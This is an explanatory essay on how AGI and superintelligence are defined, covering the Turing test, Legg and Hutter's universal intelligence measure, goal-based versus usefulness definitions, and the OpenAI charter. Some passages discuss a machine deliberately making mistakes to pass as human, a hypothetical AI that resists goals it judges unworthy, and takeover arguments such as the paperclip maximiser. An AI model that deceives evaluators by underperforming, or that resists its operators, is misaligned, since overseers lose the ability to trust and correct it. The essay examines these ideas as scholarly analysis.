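# How definitions of AGI and superintelligence describe possible AI systems: goals, usefulness, autonomy and interests

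## Where the terms come from and what a definition has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, an AI system with broad ability at or near the human level. Superintelligence (ASI) means a system that goes far beyond people in nearly all areas of thought. Neither term has an agreed definition. Most definitions describe what a system could do or what people could use it for, and very few describe how it would work inside. The definitions also conflict. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that the same system can count as AGI under one prominent definition but not under another, even when nobody disputes what the system does.

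The ambition behind AGI and superintelligence is older than either term. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955. According to *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), they proposed that people could describe the features of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate them. They were interested in intelligence as a whole rather than any single task.

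### Turing's test

Five years earlier, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked whether machines can think. He thought it absurd to fix the meaning of the words by their ordinary use, because an opinion poll could then answer the question. Instead of defining the words, he replaced the question with one about a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who has to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

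Because the answers are typed, looks, voice and strength don't affect the result, so Turing had already decided which abilities count. The game also makes human performance the target, including its weaknesses. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness takes half a minute to add 34,957 to 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing explains later that a machine built for the game would make such mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. He granted that a machine might fail because it thinks in a way very unlike a person's, so a failure shows little about whether it can think. He replied that this objection doesn't apply to a machine that passes, so a pass still counts in the machine's favour.

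Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that, by this standard, nobody could know that another person thinks either. Most later definitions of AGI follow Turing, at least in practice, and leave out inner experience.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a three-party version of his test in 2025. According to A Medley of Potpourri's *artificial general intelligence* (2026), interrogators took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations, far more often than Turing's prediction required. But five minutes of typed conversation is weak evidence of whether a system could keep a company's accounts for a year,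 and the people who introduced the term "AGI" had larger tasks in mind.

### Two coinages of "artificial general intelligence"

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper about arms races. His definition covers systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain. They can gain general knowledge and reason with it, and people could use them in almost any "phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Gubrud added that they need not resemble the brain, be "conscious", or have any competence beyond what their application requires. He was concerned with whether they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle.

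So the earliest known definition of AGI already identifies the system by its use, and the purposes it serves are those of whoever owns the factory or commands the army. Gubrud thought part of the danger was that the machines replacing people would not object. Human workers tire, go home and resist senseless wars, whereas a fully automated war machine could go into action "without delay or resistance". Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes his sentence without the words "industrial or military", which makes the definition blander.

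The people who spread the term had not read him. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level capabilities, with the working title "Real AI". In a 2013 interview, MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel said he knew this title was too edgy, because narrow AI, which is built for one sort of task, is real AI too. He recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for ideas and that Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001.

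Accounts of the term often present it as a protest against narrow AI. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says it became popular among researchers who thought their field was shrinking to single tasks such as chess, where IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, calls the term a pejorative because it implied that some of her colleagues were doing meaningful work and others were wasting their time, although the supposedly frivolous work on games later helped the whole field. Goertzel had milder reasons for adopting it. The rival label "strong AI" seemed needlessly insulting because it implied that existing systems were weak, and philosophers already used that label for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Protest was probably more important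 to the term's spread than to Goertzel's choice of it.

The book, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, defined AGI by "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", together with the ability to solve varied complex problems and to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was made. Unlike Gubrud's definition, this one requires self-control and does not mention work.

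The term "superintelligence" has a separate origin, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) recount in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* established the current term. Both defined such a system by how far it surpasses people.

### Agents, goals and benchmarks

Nearly every definition uses a few working terms, including "agent", which means a system that chooses actions in an environment to bring about a result. A robot vacuum cleaner that steers round chair legs to clean the floor is a simple agent. Researchers dispute the term's exact scope, partly because elements such as learning matter more in some fields than in others.

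A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, as an amateur pianist may play for the love of playing. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal, as someone might save money to buy a car.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI systems. Mitchell criticizes using the bar exam or the SAT, the American college entrance test, as benchmarks for language models. The score does not show whether a system is repeating its training data or can learn flexibly, and a machine may lack the skills that a person with the same score would have.

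### The choices every definition makes

Aguilera Briones finds that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) covers a longer list of such choices and argues that each depends on a view about what is worth doing or building. Five of these choices have the most effect on whether a given system meets a definition.

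A definition of AGI has to settle which tasks count. Turing left out physical ones. The coffee test, usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, includes them by requiring a machine to enter an unfamiliar home and make a pot of coffee. Mitchell says that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. If so, the definitions shifted towards what machines were good at. OpenAI's charter counts "economically valuable work" and requires a system to outperform humans at "most" of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make "most". Even a complete list of tasks would need weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a formula that gives a system an intelligence score of 3.56. Somebody else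 could always write an equally plausible formula that gives a very different score, and they see no neutral way to choose between the two.

A definition that compares AI with humans also has to settle which humans it means. A grading scheme that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023 has five levels above "no AI". According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the first level compares a system with unskilled humans, the next three use the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and the last requires outperforming everyone. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. The choice of group can greatly change what a result means. Most adults cannot translate Finnish at all, so a system needs almost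 no ability to beat the median adult at it, while one that beats the median skilled translator could do the job. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects more radically that people are not general either, since they routinely fail at large sums that any machine can do easily. On that view, "human-level" is a social comparison and doesn't define a property of a system.

A definition may require one system to do all the tasks, or allow many systems to share them. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" that measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably, without requiring the same machine to do them all. A definition also has to settle what counts as part of a system. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the parts and the parts may not be separable.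 They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

A definition also has to settle whether the system must act unsupervised. OpenAI's charter speaks of "highly autonomous" systems, and the definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book includes self-control. But Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *AGI is what you want it to be*, argues that the words "artificial general intelligence" imply only a general level of capability, not agency. The choice affects safety as well as what counts as AGI, since a system can be very capable and still do nothing until someone asks.

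Finally, a definition can measure a system's ability or its actual effect. The 2023 Google DeepMind scheme measures ability, following a principle that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists as "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". Other definitions use effect; METR's *AGI*, an overview from an organisation that tests AI systems, cites a threshold of 10 per cent growth in world GDP. The two measures can disagree, since a highly capable system might go unused because of its price or because the law forbids its use, and a mediocre one might change an industry by being cheap.

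### A chess program, a calculator and a chatbot

Deep Blue's successors beat every human alive at chess, so if chess is the only task that counts, the choice of yardstick makes no difference. On almost any other task, they score nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. Such programs sit at the lowest level of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five-level scale of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes that level as mastery of one task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to closely related ones. Narrow programs can do better on Nilsson's test, which measures the fraction of jobs done. With one program for each occupation, that fraction could in principle reach 100 per cent without a general system existing.

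In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser calls a pocket calculator "superhuman but narrow". *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the Google DeepMind grid, listing calculator software as "Non-AI" and Deep Blue as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", three levels above the lowest grade of AI. Performance cannot explain the difference, because both outperform every human at their one task. The grid seems to rely on a prior judgement about which programs count as AI, although its designers meant it to assess capabilities, not processes. The calculator might do rather well under a definition based on effects, because machines have taken over the work of the "human computer", which in Turing's time meant a person who calculated by fixed rules.

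The choice of definition matters most for chatbots. The 2023 grid classed ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI" because it at least equalled an unskilled human across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It fell short of the median skilled adult, and it still fails a test that requires making a pot of coffee. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that the language models of the time already had the most important parts of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that this assumes the things those models did badly, such as arithmetic and sticking to facts, were less important. Lambert, who defines AGI as "generally useful" AI, also thinks it has arrived. He doubts that autonomy can settle the question, because a few lines of code that keep prompting a chatbot to continue would turn it into something like an agent, and hardly anyone would accept that those lines made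 it AGI.

Aguilera Briones made a more systematic comparison using evidence from 2024 and 2025. He checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. Only the family that measures task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, including the one that measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. The economic family could not be applied without data on how much human labour the systems had replaced. He did all the scoring himself, so another reader might judge a definition differently. The systems have improved since, and OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived with its Astra model, but a model's strength does not determine which of the five families to use.

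## Intelligence defined as success at reaching goals

Most technical definitions of AGI rest on the older idea that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals in many different environments. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turned this idea into a formula. Shane Legg suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter had earlier devised a mathematical model of a perfect agent. Legg and Hutter thought the theory of computation very nearly provided a neutral way to weigh tasks, whereas Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no neutral way to do so.

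Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter started from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and looked for what they had in common. One, from a 1952 dictionary of psychology, defines intelligence as the capacity to meet new situations. Another defines it as the abilities a person needs to survive and advance within a culture. They thought the definitions shared the idea of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted a definition that would fit dogs, flies, robots and chatbots as well as people, which an IQ score cannot do because it only compares a person with other people.

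Others had used nearly the same wording. John McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and Goertzel defined it as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this view the "standard model". In his 2019 description, quoted by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Russell describes the model mainly to argue against it, because a machine that pursues a badly chosen objective with great skill can do great harm.

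### Agent, environment and reward

In Legg and Hutter's model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. They illustrate this with a game in which a player repeatedly guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent learns this after some rounds and changes its guess.

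The model includes a reward because the agent needs a way to learn what its goal is. If designers built in a single goal, each agent could do only one thing. Explaining the goal in words works with people but not very well with dogs, and it can't be assumed to work with every machine. Legg and Hutter therefore use rewards, as an animal trainer does. In a narrow sense, the dog's goal is always to get treats, but the trainer can give them for any trick.

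They also write that an agent with no goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe that intelligence, which would have no practical consequences.

### The formula

The measure adds up how well an agent does across all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, stands for the agent's "universal intelligence". The agent is π, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each next action. π can be a program or a person pressing buttons. The environment is μ, a similar rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. V(π, μ) is the average total reward that π receives in μ. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

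That limit of 1 replaces discounting, the common method of counting a reward for less the later it arrives. Discounting at a fixed rate requires choosing the rate, which determines how far ahead an intelligent agent should look. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess, and for any horizon, some task needs a longer one.

K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. An irregular string of the same length usually needs a program about as long as itself. An environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves it.

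There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, as part of intelligence. For example, almost everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would count as wrong on an IQ test.

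They also want to credit sensible choices over lucky ones. In one of their examples, a man lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" A yes wins the note and a no loses it. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player is saying yes, but this time the man pulls out a gun and shoots the player. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and lived. The measure averages over many environments and gives little weight to odd ones like this, so the sensible player still scores higher.

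An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner, which records the reward each action has brought after each observation and picks the action with the best record nine times in ten. The learner scores higher because almost every environment has some regularity that it can use. AIXI, Hutter's perfect agent, is at the top of the scale. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run it. Legg and Hutter are unsure where people belong on the scale. They suggest that a person may not score so high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. The measure has no human reference point, so it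 is of little help in judging when AI reaches "human level".

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although no finite set of checks could establish that a sequence has none. In practice, an examiner could estimate Υ by generating a large sample of environments, running the agent in each, and weighting the results by program length.

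The formula has no term for what happens inside the agent. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table, and many people feel that such a machine would have no real intelligence. Legg and Hutter say they would not care, provided that it succeeded in enough environments. Consciousness, creativity and understanding likewise matter to them only as far as they affect performance. They also leave out how much computation an agent uses, which other definitions include. They argue that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person merely because its brain is smaller.

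### Two agents in three environments

Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. (Realistic environments would need far longer programs.) Agent A is very good in the simplest environment and poor in the other two, while Agent B is mediocre in the simplest and good in the other two.

| Environment | K | Weight | A's expected reward | Added to A's score | B's expected reward | Added to B's score |
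|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Second | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Third | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.1 | 0.003125 | 0.9 | 0.028125 |
| Total | | | | 0.253125 | | 0.253125 |

The two agents tie, even though B does better in two of the three environments. Almost nine-tenths of A's score comes from the first environment.

If the complexity of the third environment falls from 5 to 3 and nothing else changes, its weight rises from 1/32 to 1/8, so A scores 0.2625 and B scores 0.3375. If instead the complexity of the first environment falls from 2 to 1, A scores about 0.478 and B about 0.378. In both cases the agents behave as they did when they tied.

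K can change like this because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. The program for chess is short in a language with a built-in command for setting up a chessboard. Formally, K refers to a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Any such machine can imitate any other if it first reads a translation program, so changing the machine lengthens the shortest programs by no more than the length of the translator. For many purposes this added length is harmless, since two hundred extra bits hardly matter to a string whose shortest program has a billion. But in the intelligence measure, a difference of two bits changes a weight by a factor of four, and the shortest programs have the greatest weights.

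Legg and Hutter (2007) acknowledged that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the reference machine, and that nobody had found an elegant solution. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the effect can be arbitrarily large unless the choice of machine is restricted.

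Their construction starts with any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing. They then describe an environment that behaves normally as long as an agent acts as the chosen agent would, but gives zero reward forever after the first different action. They choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it gets most of the weight in the score. Any other agent adds almost nothing to its score after it first acts differently. If the chosen agent is the one that does nothing, it scores almost as high as any agent can on that machine.

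A similar construction puts AIXI near the bottom of the scale. Leike and Hutter describe an environment that gives no reward from then on if an agent takes the same first action as AIXI, and full reward if it takes any other. If this environment has a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999. Building AIXI itself on a rigged machine also makes it perform badly. Its starting assumptions can make any other policy look disastrous, so that it correctly predicts only every third digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, which is worse than guessing.

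Leike and Hutter call these reference machines unnatural, but it is hard to say what would make a machine natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive a preferred machine from how easily machines can simulate one another, but the calculation had no solution. A rule could allow only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. The rule might not exclude the rigged machines either, since by Leike and Hutter's bound, a machine rigged with a tolerance of 0.001 needs a translator of only ten bits to run the standard one.

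The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that two ordinary programming languages would rank Deep Blue and the basic learner differently. Legg and Hutter had also found that the order of their simple agents was fairly stable under natural choices. However, *Universal Intelligence* lists freedom from subjective criteria among the measure's virtues, and the 2015 result contradicts that. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) attributes the problem to treating intelligence as a property of software. What software does depends on what interprets it, so a score for the software alone will depend on the choice of interpreter.

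Even if everyone accepted the same reference machine, the definition would still need a reason to give simple environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that Occam's razor does not provide one. Simplicity is a poor guide to what is worth doing well, even though it may well be a guide to which explanation is true. A program describing a hospital would be enormous, so the ability to run a hospital adds practically nothing to Υ. A game that rewards the agent for alternating between "up" and "down" adds far more. Legg and Hutter could answer that anything able to run a hospital would surely manage the game too. That is a reasonable assumption about people, but Deep Blue shows that a machine can do something difficult and fail at much easier things.

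In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) would give up the idea of a single intelligence score. On this view, calling a system intelligent is a judgement about how it copes with a particular situation, and that judgement may not hold in another.

### Whose goals count

The phrase "achieve goals" doesn't specify whose goals they are. Russell's wording refers to the machine's own objectives, while in the formula the goals come from outside the machine, because the rules of the environment determine what earns a reward.

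This difference changes the scores. Leike and Hutter describe a version of AIXI that tries to get as little reward as possible. It is just as capable as AIXI, and swapping every reward r for 1 − r would make its behaviour ideal, yet it gets the lowest score on the scale. So Υ measures both skill at pursuing the goals that the environment supplies and the disposition to pursue them, rather than skill at pursuing whatever goals an agent has.

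Legg and Hutter concede that placing the reward in the environment is a simplification. When somebody touches a hot stove, the pain comes from within the person rather than from the environment. But an agent with complete control over its own reward could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to taking drugs. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets what happens and rewards the agent accordingly. They included this system in the environment for convenience, and in either version the agent does not decide what counts as success.

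That is realistic enough for most software. As *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* points out, someone who develops an AI for a purpose also decides whether it has fulfilled that purpose, so the developer is part of the agent's environment.

### The instrumentality thesis

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that Russell's standard model and Legg and Hutter's definition share an assumption they call the instrumentality thesis, that intelligence is skill at reaching goals and includes no skill at judging which goals are worth having. They illustrate it with Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent whose final goal is a world with as many paperclips as possible. Such a world is plainly not worth having, but if the thesis is correct, an agent that made it could still be extremely intelligent. The assumption goes back at least to David Hume, who wrote that reason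 is the slave of the passions. It is closely related to the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

Under the thesis, an agent can still use a good deal of judgement about its instrumental goals, but it can't criticize its final goal. An agent that wants a car has to decide whether to save for it or borrow, and a competent one will abandon a savings plan that isn't working.

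Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that if researchers treat intelligence as purely a matter of means, their efforts to make machines more intelligent will make them better at carrying out their designers' goals but no better at questioning those goals. They ask readers to imagine a machine that could judge whether an assigned goal is worthwhile and, if it isn't, whether and how to resist. They argue that people could reasonably count this ability as part of intelligence. The choice depends on whether people want completely subservient machines or machines that can help work out what is worth pursuing.

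To support the idea that people can be more or less skilled at choosing ends, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Dewey, who saw democracy as a form of organised intelligence that brings conflicting interests into the open and judges them in the light of wider ones. One of their examples is Bina Agarwal's research on community forestry groups in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the forests, but local rules and customs obstructed their participation, which made the groups less fair and less efficient. A village deciding what its forest is for has no fixed goal to optimise yet, but it can still go about the decision well or badly. The point is fair, but the example doesn't clearly support it, because efficiency is a matter of means, and someone with a different view of fairness could deny that the women's absence made the choice of ends any worse.

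The question also affects a common argument that AI threatens human existence. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that it uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that people would lose control of a superintelligent system requires "general intelligence", whereas the premise that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal requires "instrumental intelligence". If they are right, the argument is invalid. A defender could reply that a system with enough instrumental intelligence could overpower people. Müller and Cannon accept that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

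### Open-ended intelligence

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object to giving an agent goals in advance, for a different reason. They think a definition that begins with a goal is not general enough. Setting a goal sets a problem, and in their view general intelligence begins earlier, when something first takes shape as a problem. They argue that giving the agent one universal goal that covered all the others would not help, because whatever served some of those goals would damage the rest.

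They also object that Legg and Hutter's model assumes a finished agent and a finished environment. The agent can discover how its environment behaves, but the model doesn't cover two agents that meet without knowing each other's goals and form new goals as they interact. Babies learning to talk are a hard case for any definition of this kind. Nothing they say at first is clear, so it would be strange to describe them as succeeding at a well-defined task, yet they become intelligent speakers.

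Weinbaum and Veitas use the term "open-ended intelligence" for a process in which many separate things interact without a common aim and gradually become coordinated, and stable agents with goals emerge from the coordination. Evolution is their main example. Nobody could have stated the problem an eye seems to solve before there were organisms that used light. Market prices are similar. Buyers and sellers start with different ideas of what something is worth, and prices converge as information spreads, although no participant was aiming at the final figure. Weinbaum and Veitas offer this as a complement to the usual definition of intelligence as success at reaching goals, which they think works well once an agent's goals have settled.

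Measurement is the weakest part of the proposal. Weinbaum and Veitas want to combine integration, or how far the parts of a system depend on each other, with complexity, or how many distinct behaviours the whole system can show. Both matter because parts that ignore each other don't form a system, and parts that always do the same thing give it few distinct behaviours. But they do not say how to combine the two quantities, and their formula for complexity doesn't match their description of it. They write that a collection of completely independent agents has the highest complexity. The formula, however, adds up how much information one part of the collection gives about the rest, which is zero for independent agents. They present the formulas as preliminary and are not sure that anyone can quantify the process in general. Legg and Hutter's measure depends on an arbitrary choice of machine,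 but two people who made the same choice would agree on what the measure meant.

### Whether a measure of means should judge ends

A defender of the goal-based definition can say that intelligence can be measured without judging a system's goals, which people can assess separately. A driving test can be a good test of driving even if a getaway driver passes it. Keeping intelligence and goals apart also lets people say that a system is very intelligent and is doing something terrible. If "intelligent" implied "has worthwhile goals", the paperclip maximiser would count as stupid, and it would be harder to explain why anyone should fear it.

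This is a good defence of Russell's wording, which refers to the machine's own objectives, but a less convincing defence of the formula. Suppose that agent A could earn 0.9 in the first of the three environments but refuses to do the task because it judges it to be wrong. It earns nothing there, and its total falls from 0.253125 to 0.028125. If it had been unable to do the task, its score would have been the same. A developer who trained systems to raise their Υ would therefore be training them not to refuse. Scoring agents only on the goals they accept would avoid this, but an agent could then improve its score by accepting only easy goals.

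Another argument for the goal-based definition is safety. A machine that can reject its designers' goals may replace good ones with worse ones, and nobody can check the new goals before they form. Weinbaum and Veitas were not writing about safety, but they add to this worry by admitting that open-ended intelligence seems inherently unpredictable in what it finally produces, and therefore difficult to harness for a useful purpose.

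The safety of a machine that never questions its goals depends on the people who set them. The paperclip maximiser causes harm by faithfully pursuing a foolish goal, and in 1997 Gubrud worried about armies of machines that would never object to a senseless war.

The machine that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues imagine forms its own view of an assignment and may also resist it, and these two abilities carry very different risks. A system could object to an instruction, explain its reasons and still stop whenever its operators insisted, so people would benefit from its judgement without having to rely on it. Russell's alternative to the standard model is a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences but is uncertain what they are, which gives it a reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off. Such a machine would often question the literal wording of its instructions but never whether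 human preferences are the right thing to serve, so its intelligence would still apply only to the means of serving them.

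## AGI defined by useful work

Usefulness definitions identify AGI by the work a system can do or by its effect on the economy. They weight tasks roughly by what people will pay for them, whereas Legg and Hutter's scale gives almost no weight to the ability to run a hospital. The best-known usefulness definition comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

### The OpenAI Charter, phrase by phrase

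In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. By AGI it means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company also promises that if a careful rival comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that rival and start helping it, typically once the rival has a better than even chance of succeeding within two years. Estimating that chance requires deciding what would count as success, but the charter does not explain the terms of its definition any further.

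"Highly autonomous" rules out ordinary tools. A spreadsheet lets one accountant do the work of several, but the accountant still decides what to put in it. In a definition about work, the phrase presumably means that the system needs little supervision, and a system that occasionally asks for approval could still be "highly" autonomous.

"Outperform humans" could refer to quality, speed or cost. If a system drafted contracts slightly worse than a solicitor but at a hundredth of the price, many clients would choose it, although it had not outperformed the solicitor at drafting. Very few would choose a system that drafted better than any solicitor but cost ten times as much. The charter also doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that AI companies' definitions could refer to the best human at a task, an average one or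 one picked at random. For an employer, the relevant comparison is with whoever would otherwise get the job, who is seldom any of these.

The "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's definition includes physical work. Google DeepMind's definition, which Fletcher and Khan quote, covers "most cognitive tasks", so a system could meet it without being able to lift a patient or mend a roof. A system with no body could meet OpenAI's definition only if more than half of all economic value came from work that needs no body.

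"Most" presumably means more than half, but the charter does not say whether to count tasks, jobs, hours or pay. If a hospital employs ninety cleaners at $20,000 each and ten surgeons at $300,000 each, the surgeons hold a tenth of the jobs but earn more than 60 per cent of the pay. A system that could replace only the surgeons would therefore do most of the work if work is counted by pay, as the phrase "economically valuable" suggests.

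### Four other tests

Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005 to replace Turing's. The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his condition for passing: "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". The sample jobs on his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so he meant physical jobs to count too. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks the test as more demanding than one of Goertzel's, in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree. But it is easier than the charter's definition in one respect, because a machine only has to do each job well enough to satisfy an employer. Nilsson measures progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do, which gives a figure at every stage, so nobody has to decide how much work counts as "most". However, this measure gives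 every job equal weight, so a cleaner's job counts as much as a surgeon's.

In 2023, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed testing an AI by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The AI has to find a product that people want, negotiate with a manufacturer and run the marketing, while humans approve some steps and open the bank account. Suleyman called this level of ability "artificial capable intelligence", a stage he placed before AGI.

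An AI that passes the test by turning $100,000 into $1 million benefits the account's owner, but not necessarily the customers, since it could make the money by selling them shoddy products. It could also pass by luck. A fair bet at nine to one would produce the same return one time in ten, and guessing which toy will be fashionable at Christmas is a similar gamble, so a single pass would be weak evidence of skill. A single failure would also be weak evidence of a lack of skill, because hardly any human shopkeeper could pass.

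Surveys of AI researchers use the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which has two quite different definitions. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. In their 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine could meet the first definition with ordinary performance in just over half of all professions. The second is the strictest of these tests and the only one that mentions cost. Both compare machines with workers as an employer would when deciding whether to hire a person or use a machine.

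The 2023 survey also shows how much wording can change a forecast. The median respondent gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047, but of "full automation of labor" only by 2116. Both questions told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The main difference was that the first asked about tasks and the second about occupations. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Much of the 69-year gap therefore seems to come from how people picture a "task" and an "occupation". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the gap among framing effects in a later chapter. Its summary instead explains that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which can't be the whole explanation because both questions set adoption aside.

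Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often translate this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The definition involves no comparison with human workers and depends only on the size of the change, so a transformation that made most people worse off would still count.

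A system could be highly capable for years before it transformed anything. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates three stages: a capability exists somewhere, companies build it into widely used products, and its effects become visible in wages, productivity or national security. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to appear. AI may spread faster, as ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but the stages could still be years apart. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

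Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also prefers the term "transformative AI" but uses a different test for it. As Fletcher and Khan describe his "Economic Turing Test", an AI passes for a particular job if an employer who does not know it is an AI hires it. Transformative AI arrives when AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Mann's version specifies what "most" refers to, which the charter left open, but weighting by money creates another problem.

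### The problem of "most"

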